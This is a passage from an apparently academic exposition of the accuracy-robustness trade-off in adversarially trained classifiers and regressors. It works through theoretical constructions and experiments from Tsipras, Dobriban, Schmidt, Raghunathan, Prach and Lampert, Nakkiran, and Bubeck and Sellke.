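In the last regression example, the most accurate predictor was not the most robust one, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor's form. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the same is true of image classification. On their account, a robust classifier has to ignore the many faint cues that make an ordinary classifier so accurate, because a small perturbation can reverse them all at once. More data and computing power would not help, because the classifier would have to ignore these cues however accurately it had learned them.

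### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial dataset to prove that the trade-off can be unavoidable. The dataset has two equally likely labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input has $d+1$ numerical features. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ (0.95 in their example) and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small, and standard deviation 1.

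Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the first feature.

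An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature, which moves each one's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign, so the classifier that relies on it is still right 95% of the time.

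A classifier could also combine the two kinds of feature, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits what any combination can achieve. For a budget of at least $2\eta$, every classifier $f$ satisfies

$$1 - R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,R(f).$$

The left-hand side is robust accuracy. With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with a standard accuracy of 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At a standard accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%. At 95%, the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

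The proof matches attacked inputs with unaltered ones. If an input has label +1 and a first feature of +1, and the adversary reverses its weak features, no classifier can distinguish it from an unaltered input with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. A classifier that outputs +1 is right about the attacked input and wrong about the unaltered one. Such attacked inputs make up a share $p$ of their class, while the unaltered inputs that resemble them make up a share $1-p$ of theirs. Each unit of standard risk from these unaltered inputs therefore adds $p/(1-p)$ units of robust accuracy. If the first feature was wrong before the attack, the same matching adds only $(1-p)/p$ units, which is no more because $p$ is at least one half. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

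This proof does not depend on the training data or the form of the classifier, so the limit applies even to the Bayes-optimal classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also show what classifier training would produce with a linear score, hinge loss and slightly stronger cues ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$). Ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of $p$ by both measures.

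The dual norm explains why adversarial training drops the weak features. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can lower the score for the correct label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the hinge loss under attack is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

A positive weight $w_i$ on a weak feature adds $\eta w_i$ to the correct score on average, but $\varepsilon w_i$ to the penalty. When $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, the penalty grows at least twice as much as the average score, so the best weight is zero.

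### A Gaussian example

A trade-off can arise even if the adversary can only cancel the weak cues, not reverse them. Suppose two equally likely classes follow normal distributions with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and within each class the features are independent with variance 1. The vector $\mu$ has one coordinate of 1.5 and 400 coordinates of 0.1. The adversary has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

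A linear rule predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. The quantity $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the rule is right, is normal with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. The adversary can lower it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ on every input. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, then

$$\text{standard accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

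The penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is the same as before, but here it reduces the score inside $\Phi$ instead of being added to the risk.

Standard accuracy is highest when the weights equal the means, $w = \mu$. Then $w\cdot\mu = 1.5^2 + 400 \times 0.1^2 = 6.25$ and $\|w\|_2 = 2.5$, so the standard accuracy is $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4%. The weights sum to 41.5, so the penalty is 4.15. Subtracting this from $w\cdot\mu$ leaves 2.10, so the robust accuracy is $\Phi(2.10/2.5) = \Phi(0.84)$, or 80.0%.

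Almost all of that penalty comes from the weak features. Together they contribute 4.00 to the average score, and the adversary removes all of it, so under attack they add only noise. A rule that uses only the large feature has a standard accuracy of $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93.3%, and a robust accuracy of $\Phi(1.5 - 0.1) = \Phi(1.4)$, or 91.9%.

This rule has the highest possible robust accuracy. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the best linear rule moves each mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero, and uses the results as weights. Here the weights are 1.4 for the large feature and zero for the others. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) confirms that nonlinear rules cannot do better.

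Between the two extremes lie rules that give the weak features some weight, but less than the best standard rule does:

| Weight on the weak features, relative to the best standard rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Half | 99.1% | 87.8% |
| A quarter | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| None | 93.3% | 91.9% |

The last step, from a quarter of the weight to none, raises robust accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and lowers standard accuracy by 4.7. Someone who cared about both would probably stop before that, so judging the trade-off by the most robust classifier can overstate how much standard accuracy is lost in gaining a useful amount of robustness.

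The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the size of the budget. If the budget falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the best robust rule keeps the weak features at reduced weight. Its standard accuracy is then 99.1% and its robust accuracy 96.1%, compared with 99.4% and 95.3% for the best standard rule. Halving the budget thus cuts the loss of standard accuracy from 6.1 percentage points to 0.3. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) gives a more general result about small budgets. If the class of models is flexible enough, robust classifiers lose at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in what the paper calls geometric accuracy. This loss vanishes as the budget shrinks to zero, but it need not be small at the budgets that researchers use.

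With an $\ell_2$ budget, the trade-off in this example disappears. The penalty becomes $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and dividing by $\|w\|_2$ leaves the constant $\varepsilon$, so the robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2} - \varepsilon\right).$$

The weights that maximise standard accuracy now maximise robust accuracy as well. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the best rule by both measures has a standard accuracy of 99.4% and a robust accuracy of 97.7%. Worst-case risk still has a lower bound, but a rule can reach it without losing standard accuracy.

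### Unequal classes and unequal variances

The $\ell_2$ result relies on the classes being equally common. Dobriban and colleagues show that with unequal classes, no classifier of any form can minimise both the standard and the robust risk. In one of their examples, 20% of inputs belong to the positive class, $\mu$ has length 1, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5. We can measure each input by its position along the line through the two class means, which lie at −1 and +1. The best standard rule predicts "positive" above 0.69, because an input midway between the means more often belongs to the larger, negative class.

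An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move every input that far towards the other class. For a rule that cuts this line at a single point, the problem is then the same as if the means were at −0.5 and +0.5. An input's position is now weaker evidence of its class, so the class frequencies should count for more, and the best robust rule raises the cut to 1.39.

| | Cut at 0.69 | Cut at 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
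| Standard risk | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case risk | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Unaltered positive inputs classified correctly | 62% | 35% |

The overall loss is 2.5 percentage points, but the loss in the rare class is much larger. If the positive inputs were tumours on medical scans, the robust rule would miss almost two thirds of them even without an adversary. The standard rule does slightly worse under attack than a rule that always predicts "negative", which has a worst-case risk of 20%.

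With three classes, the best robust rule can ignore one of them entirely. Suppose the class means are −1, 0 and 1, the class frequencies are 35%, 30% and 35%, and the budget is 0.4. The best standard rule assigns the interval from about −0.35 to 0.35 to the middle class. This interval is 0.69 wide, so an adversary who can move inputs by 0.4 in either direction can push every input out of it. The interval is then useless under attack, and it also brings the boundaries closer to the outer classes. According to the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, the best robust rule that divides the line into one interval per class gives the middle class no interval, so it never recognises that class. Compared with the best standard rule, it lowers the worst-case risk from 58.0% to 49.2% and raises the standard risk only from 39.8% to 41.1%.

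A trade-off under an $\ell_2$ budget can also occur between equally common classes if the features have different variances. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves this for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model receives a prompt with labelled examples of a task, followed by a new input to classify. Its parameters stay fixed, so it must infer the task from the examples. Each task has two equally likely Gaussian classes. All tasks share the same means and variances, but each has its own random rotation of the inputs. The adversary can alter only the new input.

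Kumano's theorem assumes infinitely many training tasks, infinitely many examples in each prompt and enough layers. Under these conditions, the adversarially trained model reaches the lowest possible standard error if the independent directions in which the class means differ all have the same variance. Otherwise, its standard error stays above that minimum by a positive constant, however small the budget.

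Suppose feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$. The best standard rule gives it the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, which favors low-variance features. The best robust rule uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i + \tau)$, where $\tau$ is a positive number that grows with the budget. If all the variances are equal, the two sets of weights differ only in scale and give the same predictions. If the variances differ, adding $\tau$ proportionally reduces the weights of the low-variance features the most.

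For example, suppose one feature has mean 1.5 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Much like the average of many weak cues, the second feature is precise but easy to shift. The weights that maximize standard accuracy are 1.5 and 20, and they give a standard accuracy of 99.4% and a robust accuracy of 81.5% under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2. The weights that maximize robust accuracy under the same budget are about 1.40 and 2.52, and they give a standard accuracy of 96.6% and a robust accuracy of 92.3%.

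The theorem does not give the size of the loss in general, and the loss could be very small. Kumano also trained ordinary nonlinear six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs. These models had finite data, so the results do not show whether any loss would remain with unlimited data.

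### A bound for any distribution

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, drops the assumption of Gaussian data and asks what happens when an accurate model has to change its output sharply over short distances. In the regression version, the loss is half the squared error, $\ell = (f(x)-y)^2/2$. Take an input $X$ with label $Y$ and a permitted perturbation $\delta$, and split the change in the prediction into two errors:

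$$f(X+\delta) - f(X) = \big[f(X+\delta) - Y\big] + \big[Y - f(X)\big].$$

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so the squared change is at most four times the sum of the two losses. Choose $\delta$ to make the change as large as possible for each input, and then average over the data. This gives

$$S_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(X+\delta)-f(X)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; 4\big[R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\big].$$

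The quantity $S_\varepsilon(f)$ is the mean squared local change in the model's prediction. If a perturbation within the budget changes the prediction a lot, the prediction cannot be close to the label both before and after.

Label noise sets a second limit. Let $Y'$ be another label for the same input, independent of the first. The same argument shows that $\mathbb{E}(Y-Y')^2$ is at most $8R(f)$, and so at most $4[R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)]$. Bahmani's version of the combined result is

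$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{6}\max\big\{S_\varepsilon(f),\; \mathbb{E}(Y-Y')^2\big\}.$$

The constant is one sixth instead of one quarter because the bound comes from a more general lemma that can also compare inputs with different labels. That lemma splits the difference into three parts instead of two.

The bound is simpler for 0-1 loss. If the adversary can change a classifier's answer on an input, the old and new answers cannot both be right, so the two risks must add up to at least the share of inputs where such a change is possible. For the best standard rule in the Gaussian example, with its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, that share is 20.0% and the two risks add up to 20.7%, so the bound is nearly exact.

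Bahmani's inequality applies to one model at a time, like the Lipschitz bound of the previous section. If $S_\varepsilon(f)$ is large, then $f$ is either inaccurate or fragile, but some other model might be neither. The trade-off is unavoidable only if *every* model with near-optimal standard risk has a large local change.

One example is the rapidly oscillating target $Y = \sin(100X)$, with no noise and with $X$ spread evenly over many waves. Each wave is about 0.063 long, so an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can reach both a peak and a trough from any input. The predictor $f(x) = \sin(100x)$ has a standard risk of 0 and a mean squared local change of 2.77. By Bahmani's bound, its worst-case risk is at least 0.46, and the exact value is 1.39. Any other accurate predictor must follow nearly the same waves, so it also has a high worst-case risk. Always predicting 0 gives a standard risk and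 a worst-case risk of 0.25. No predictor has a lower worst-case risk, because the adversary can move inputs with opposite targets to the same point.

By contrast, in the earlier example with inputs at +1 and −1, the line $f(x) = x$ changes near the data, but a predictor that is flat there is just as accurate. The line's local change therefore doesn't show that the best predictor must change locally.

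Bahmani also studies regression on powers of a linear score, $(w\cdot x)^k$, and concludes that robustness becomes harder to achieve as the power increases. Suppose the score is standard normal and the adversary can move it by up to 0.2. The mean square of the largest change the adversary can cause in the output is 4.0% of the mean squared output for $k=1$, 6.2% for $k=2$ and 8.9% for $k=3$.

The bound is imprecise because it is so general. In the regression problem with noise from the previous section, $f(x) = x$ has a mean squared local change of 0.04 when the budget is 0.2, while $\mathbb{E}(Y-Y')^2$ is 0.5. The bound is then 0.083, set entirely by the noise, although the two risks add to 0.35 (with the loss halved). It does not reveal the small trade-off that the exact calculation found. Bahmani's result can show that worst-case risk must be many times the best standard risk, but it is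 too coarse to explain a loss of a few percentage points.

### From constructed data to photographs

A natural objection is that all of these theorems concern data invented to produce a trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their construction implicitly assumes that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. The assumption lies in the choice of $p$. If the first feature were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak features and make no errors, with or without an adversary.

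Dobriban and colleagues defend Gaussian models by arguing that they approximate many real datasets well. But a good overall approximation may not be enough here. Two Gaussian classes with the same variances always overlap, so some inputs lie close to any boundary between them. Photographs of pigs and airliners, by contrast, need not overlap at all. Bahmani likewise warns against generalising from specific models, because most of the models researchers have analysed have a simple, nearly optimal predictor.

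Tsipras and colleagues offer more direct evidence from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels with a very slight correlation with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a certain threshold, much as the theory predicts. On the training images, it lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. (The published figures for test images contain an error, since they put the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier above its standard accuracy.)

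They then used ordinary training but gave the classifier only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. Beyond a certain point, adding more weakly correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the experiment changes which pixels are available and keeps the training method fixed. With only a few strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was even more robust than the adversarially trained one.

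However, these results may depend on the classifiers being linear. Tsipras and colleagues also trained a small neural network on all ten digits, a harder task. With the same budget of 0.2, adversarial training only lowered its standard accuracy from 99.3% to 99.0%, and its robust accuracy was 92.9%. With a budget of 0.1, its standard accuracy did not fall. The weak pixels that a linear classifier needed were evidently not essential for recognising digits.

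The losses on CIFAR-10 were much larger. Standard accuracy was 92.2% for an ordinary network, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% for networks adversarially trained at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues tested whether training only on altered images caused the loss. At 8/255, adding an equal number of unaltered images raised standard accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. This resembles the partial weights in the Gaussian example, where a classifier can regain standard accuracy by giving up some robustness. But not all of the loss can have been unavoidable, because the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a standard accuracy of 93.6% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

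A deeper problem is that the attack can change which label is more likely given the input. In the construction with 10,000 weak features, suppose a typical input has a correct first feature and the adversary reverses the others. Someone who knows the distribution and sees only the altered input would then put the odds at more than three million to one in favour of the opposite label. The formula still counts predicting that label as an error, so the construction violates Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption about labels.

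One could reply that people decide what a photograph shows, and that adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a pig does not make it a photograph of an airliner. This justifies keeping the original label for the altered picture, but it also weakens the case for a trade-off. If people can always name the object in both pictures, human vision is an accurate and robust classifier, so the data do not rule out such a classifier.

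Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than the best models on some image benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle cues that people ignore. If so, faint cues predict the labels of some pictures better than anything a person can see. The trade-off would be unavoidable for those pictures if no other robust cue identifies them, and its size would depend on how common they are. Tsipras and colleagues add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's models may get part of their accuracy from brittle cues and lose it when adversarial training removes those cues. This plausibly explains why current robust models are less accurate, but if such a classifier exists, a better model could avoid the loss.

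## The view that scarce data and simple models cause the trade-off

Many researchers take human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists, so they have to explain why training does not find it. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) distinguishes three possible reasons: robust learning may need more examples, it may need more computation, or a robust classifier may have to be more complex than the models engineers train. Most of the theory concerns the number of examples and the complexity of the classifier.

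### Why robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares standard and robust learning on the same data, drawn from two equally likely Gaussian classes with opposite means. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear score.

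Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 in the positive class and noise with standard deviation 5. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the score of a new input, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. Against an adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the same classifier is almost always wrong. The adversary lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, and errors in absolute weights add up instead of cancelling. Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights, which raises the robust accuracy to about 29% with four examples and above 99% with ten.

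In general, about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for $d$ features, provided the noise is at most of order $d^{1/4}$ and the budget is neither very small nor above a quarter of the typical mean. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can succeed with much less data. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any method's expected robust accuracy is barely above 50%.

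The proof treats each mean as a draw from a standard normal distribution. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of each mean is still close to zero. If every estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract the estimates from positive inputs and add them to negative ones. The two classes are then indistinguishable given the training data, so the learner has to guess. The adversary needs only one perturbation per class, and these perturbations don't depend on which classifier the learner chose.

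The number of examples needed also depends on the form of the data. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it can learn robustly from one example. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that this explains why researchers had made faster progress on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a rounding layer to their networks greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

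Their CIFAR-10 network shows the shortage of data most clearly. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified nearly all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Its standard accuracy on the test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

Scarce data explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost standard accuracy. In the Gaussian example, using the true means as weights gives the best accuracy on unaltered inputs and nearly perfect robust accuracy. Training on too few examples leaves the classifier vulnerable to altered inputs, but nothing in the example makes a robust classifier less accurate on unaltered ones.

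### How correct examples can raise standard risk

Raghunathan and colleagues describe how robust training can lower standard accuracy even when every label is correct. They study linear regression without noise, in which the true rule makes no errors with or without an adversary. The learner has fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. It chooses the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

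Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is (0, 0, 2), so the first weight is wrong by 2 and the others are right. If we add an altered input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 2, the shortest weight vector that fits both examples is (1, 1, 2). The extra example halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 1 in the second.

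Whether this helps depends on how large the two features usually are. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, the standard risk is the sum of each squared weight error times the mean square of its feature. With mean squares of 1 and 10, the risk rises from 4 to 11. If both mean squares were 1, it would fall from 4 to 2. The general formula of Raghunathan and colleagues splits the change in risk into a reduction from fitting the new example, which is never negative, and a possible increase from errors in other directions. In the first case, the reduction is 11 and the increase is 18.

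The trade-off arises because training favors short weight vectors, while the risk depends on which features vary most. It disappears when all features vary equally, or when the examples cover every direction and so fully determine the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore expect the trade-off to shrink with more training data, as it did in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

The proposed remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model learns from the labelled examples and then labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs. The robust model must fit the labelled examples and their altered copies while staying close to the ordinary model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs show which features are usually large. In the example, they would show that the second feature varies most, so the robust model would give it a small weight. With unlimited unlabelled inputs,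 the first and second weights would be about 1.82 and 0.18, and the standard risk would be 0.36, well below the ordinary model's 4.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression, this method never raises standard risk above that of the ordinary model and makes worst-case risk equal to standard risk. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the method removed most of the difference when the true function was a staircase. An ordinary fit to a few points on the staircase was a nearly straight line, which was accurate overall. Without the method, a robust fit followed the steps near the training points but was very inaccurate elsewhere. The method works here because the ordinary model can predict well from a few labels. If it predicted poorly, the robust model would copy its mistakes.

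### The part of the trade-off that more data cannot remove

With label noise, more data can have the opposite effect. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculate both risks exactly for Gaussian features and an $\ell_2$ adversary, in the limit where the numbers of examples and weights grow in a fixed ratio. This lets them separate the increase in risk caused by limited data from the increase that remains with unlimited data.

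The unlimited-data case is the many-feature version of the earlier regression problem with noise. The most robust weights are the true weights multiplied by a factor below 1. Javanmard and colleagues plot a case where the noise and the signal have equal strength and the budget is 0.5. Their formulas give a best factor of about 0.52 for this case. Compared with the true weights, the scaled weights lower the worst-case risk from 2.05 to 1.76 but raise the standard risk from 1.00 to 1.23, even with unlimited data.

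With limited data, the effect of adversarial training on standard risk depends on the number of examples per weight. When there were fewer examples than weights, training with a small or moderate budget lowered standard risk. With ten examples per weight, standard risk hardly changed at first, then rose quickly as the budget grew. This is probably because adversarial training shrinks the weights, which helps when a small noisy sample has inflated them but hurts when the learner has already estimated them well. As the data increase, adversarial training approaches the best possible combinations of the two risks, but the trade-off between them remains.

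The two regression results differ mainly because of noise. If we set the noise to zero in the formulas of Javanmard and colleagues, the true weights minimise both risks for any budget below $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the trade-off with unlimited data disappears. With noise, even the most accurate model makes errors that the adversary can enlarge, so smaller weights can reduce the adversarial risk even though they slightly increase the ordinary errors. As in the earlier regression problem, the result depends on scoring altered inputs against their original targets.

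### A robust classifier that is almost impossible to learn

If the only robust rule is complicated, the shortage of data can be far worse than in the Gaussian example. Prach and Lampert construct such a case in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Every input has $d-1$ large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is some fixed function of them. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

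An accurate classifier can read just the sign of the last feature. An adversary with a tiny budget can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to infer the label from the large features. Such a classifier exists, because it could round the large features and look up the label in a complete table. But if the label can be any function of the large features, knowing the label for one combination doesn't help predict the label for any other.

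For 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction needs only 23 features. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner is right half the time on average on the rest, so its overall robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A model that ignored the tiny feature would also do no better than chance on most unaltered inputs.

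Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough whenever a robust classifier exists and the features lie in a bounded range. With that much data, nearly every new input is close to a training example whose label the learner can copy. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so this approach would need far more examples than anyone could collect. In practice, images can be learned robustly only if their labels follow much simpler rules than a random table.

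To find out what limits real classifiers, Prach and Lampert trained networks whose robustness can be proved because their Lipschitz constant is 1. They used CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255.

Limited capacity did not seem to be the problem. A simple network of this kind reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images, even at a budget of 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert caution that a network able to fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small for all possible images. One architecture of theirs could reach either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the training loss. Restricting the Lipschitz constant to 1 therefore did not stop the network from generalising on unaltered images.

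The amount of data mattered much more. Doubling the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, while extra computation helped less and gave diminishing returns. This is good evidence that data limit the certified accuracy of these networks, but less direct evidence about robustness in general, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

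Prach and Lampert then looked for something like the tiny feature in real pictures. They used principal components, which are the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from most variance to least. Removing the first 512 components of CIFAR-10 leaves only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on this remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but a network trained on them alone classified only 43% correctly. When they combined these 16 with the faint components and left out those in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy and robust training only 35%.

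CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that predict the label well and are easy for an adversary to erase. Prach and Lampert take this as a sign that the dataset resembles their construction, but Tsipras and colleagues would expect the same patterns. The two groups disagree about whether the remaining, larger patterns determine the label. This experiment cannot settle that, because a network could fail to learn such a rule from 50,000 images even if the rule exists.

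### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

Nakkiran considers the case where data are unlimited but the class of models is too simple. In the first example, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5.

With 40,000 features, a linear classifier that adds them all up is right 99.997% of the time. For an input with label +1, the sum is about 800, give or take 200. The adversary can lower it by 20,000, so this classifier is almost always wrong under attack. The most robust linear rule without a constant term uses a single feature and is right 51% of the time, with or without an adversary. The trade-off among these linear rules is severe, but a classifier that rounds each feature before adding is right 99.997% of the time, even under attack.

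The rounding step makes the trade-off easy to avoid in this example, as it did in the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues. Nakkiran's second example has no similarly easy solution. The label is a function of many binary features that is extremely slow to compute, and one small extra feature reveals the label. The construction is almost the same as Prach and Lampert's, but here even a learner that knew the function exactly would need exponential time to classify an altered input. Nakkiran concedes that functions this hard are unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that a function too hard for neural networks of a given size would be more realistic.

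The examples prove that little can be inferred about the data from a trade-off within one class of models. They leave open whether current networks are too simple, and Prach and Lampert's robust fit to the training images is slight evidence that the networks are not.

### The law of robustness

A more general argument about model size comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider a model with $p$ adjustable parameters that fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ features. The labels are noisy numbers between −1 and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, so on new data no model can have a mean squared error below it. If the model's mean squared error on the *training* data is at most $\sigma^2 - \kappa$, for some positive $\kappa$, then with high probability

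$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm and the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A model with a small $L$ therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, although roughly $n$ are enough to fit the data without regard to smoothness.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not enormous and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

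The proof starts with a single function, chosen before the data arrive. Suppose the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can be near +1 on many inputs or near −1 on many inputs, but not both. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ appreciably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

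This result requires label noise. If the label always equalled the first feature, a linear model with one weight would fit any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of $L = 1$. When the labels are noisy, a model whose training error is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ must have memorised some of the noise. Two nearby inputs can then have quite different labels, and the model has to change sharply between them unless it has enough parameters to fit the noise smoothly.

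For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A model with 10 million parameters would have $\sqrt{nd/p} = 3.9$, and reducing this to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. This calculation assumes inputs with a length of about 1 and omits the factor $\kappa/\sigma$, which is at most 1. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 100, using it in place of $d$ would give $\sqrt{nd/p} = 0.71$ for the model with 10 million parameters.

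Bubeck and Sellke similarly use the law to estimate that a robust MNIST model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters, assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust model needs at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained image network had at the time. They call this discussion highly speculative, partly because the MNIST experiments used $\ell_\infty$ budgets and measured robust accuracy on test images, whereas the law concerns $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constants and training error.

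The constants that the formula leaves out also matter. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, in which $\kappa/512$ replaces $\kappa/\sigma$. The value in the CIFAR-10 example then falls from 3.9 to less than 0.01, which any useful classifier would exceed. The law describes how the necessary size grows with the data, but engineers cannot yet use it to decide how large a particular network should be.

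Another difficulty is that the law concerns the global Lipschitz constant, and a model can be steep between data points but flat around them. Fitting noise also does not improve accuracy on new inputs. Training could stop once the model's error reached the noise level, and the law would then place no limit on the model's smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke point this out and note that other researchers' experiments had already confirmed that stopping early helps. So the law describes a trade-off between smoothness and *training* error for models of limited size, and does not show that a model with low standard risk must have high worst-case risk.

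### Other networks and other data

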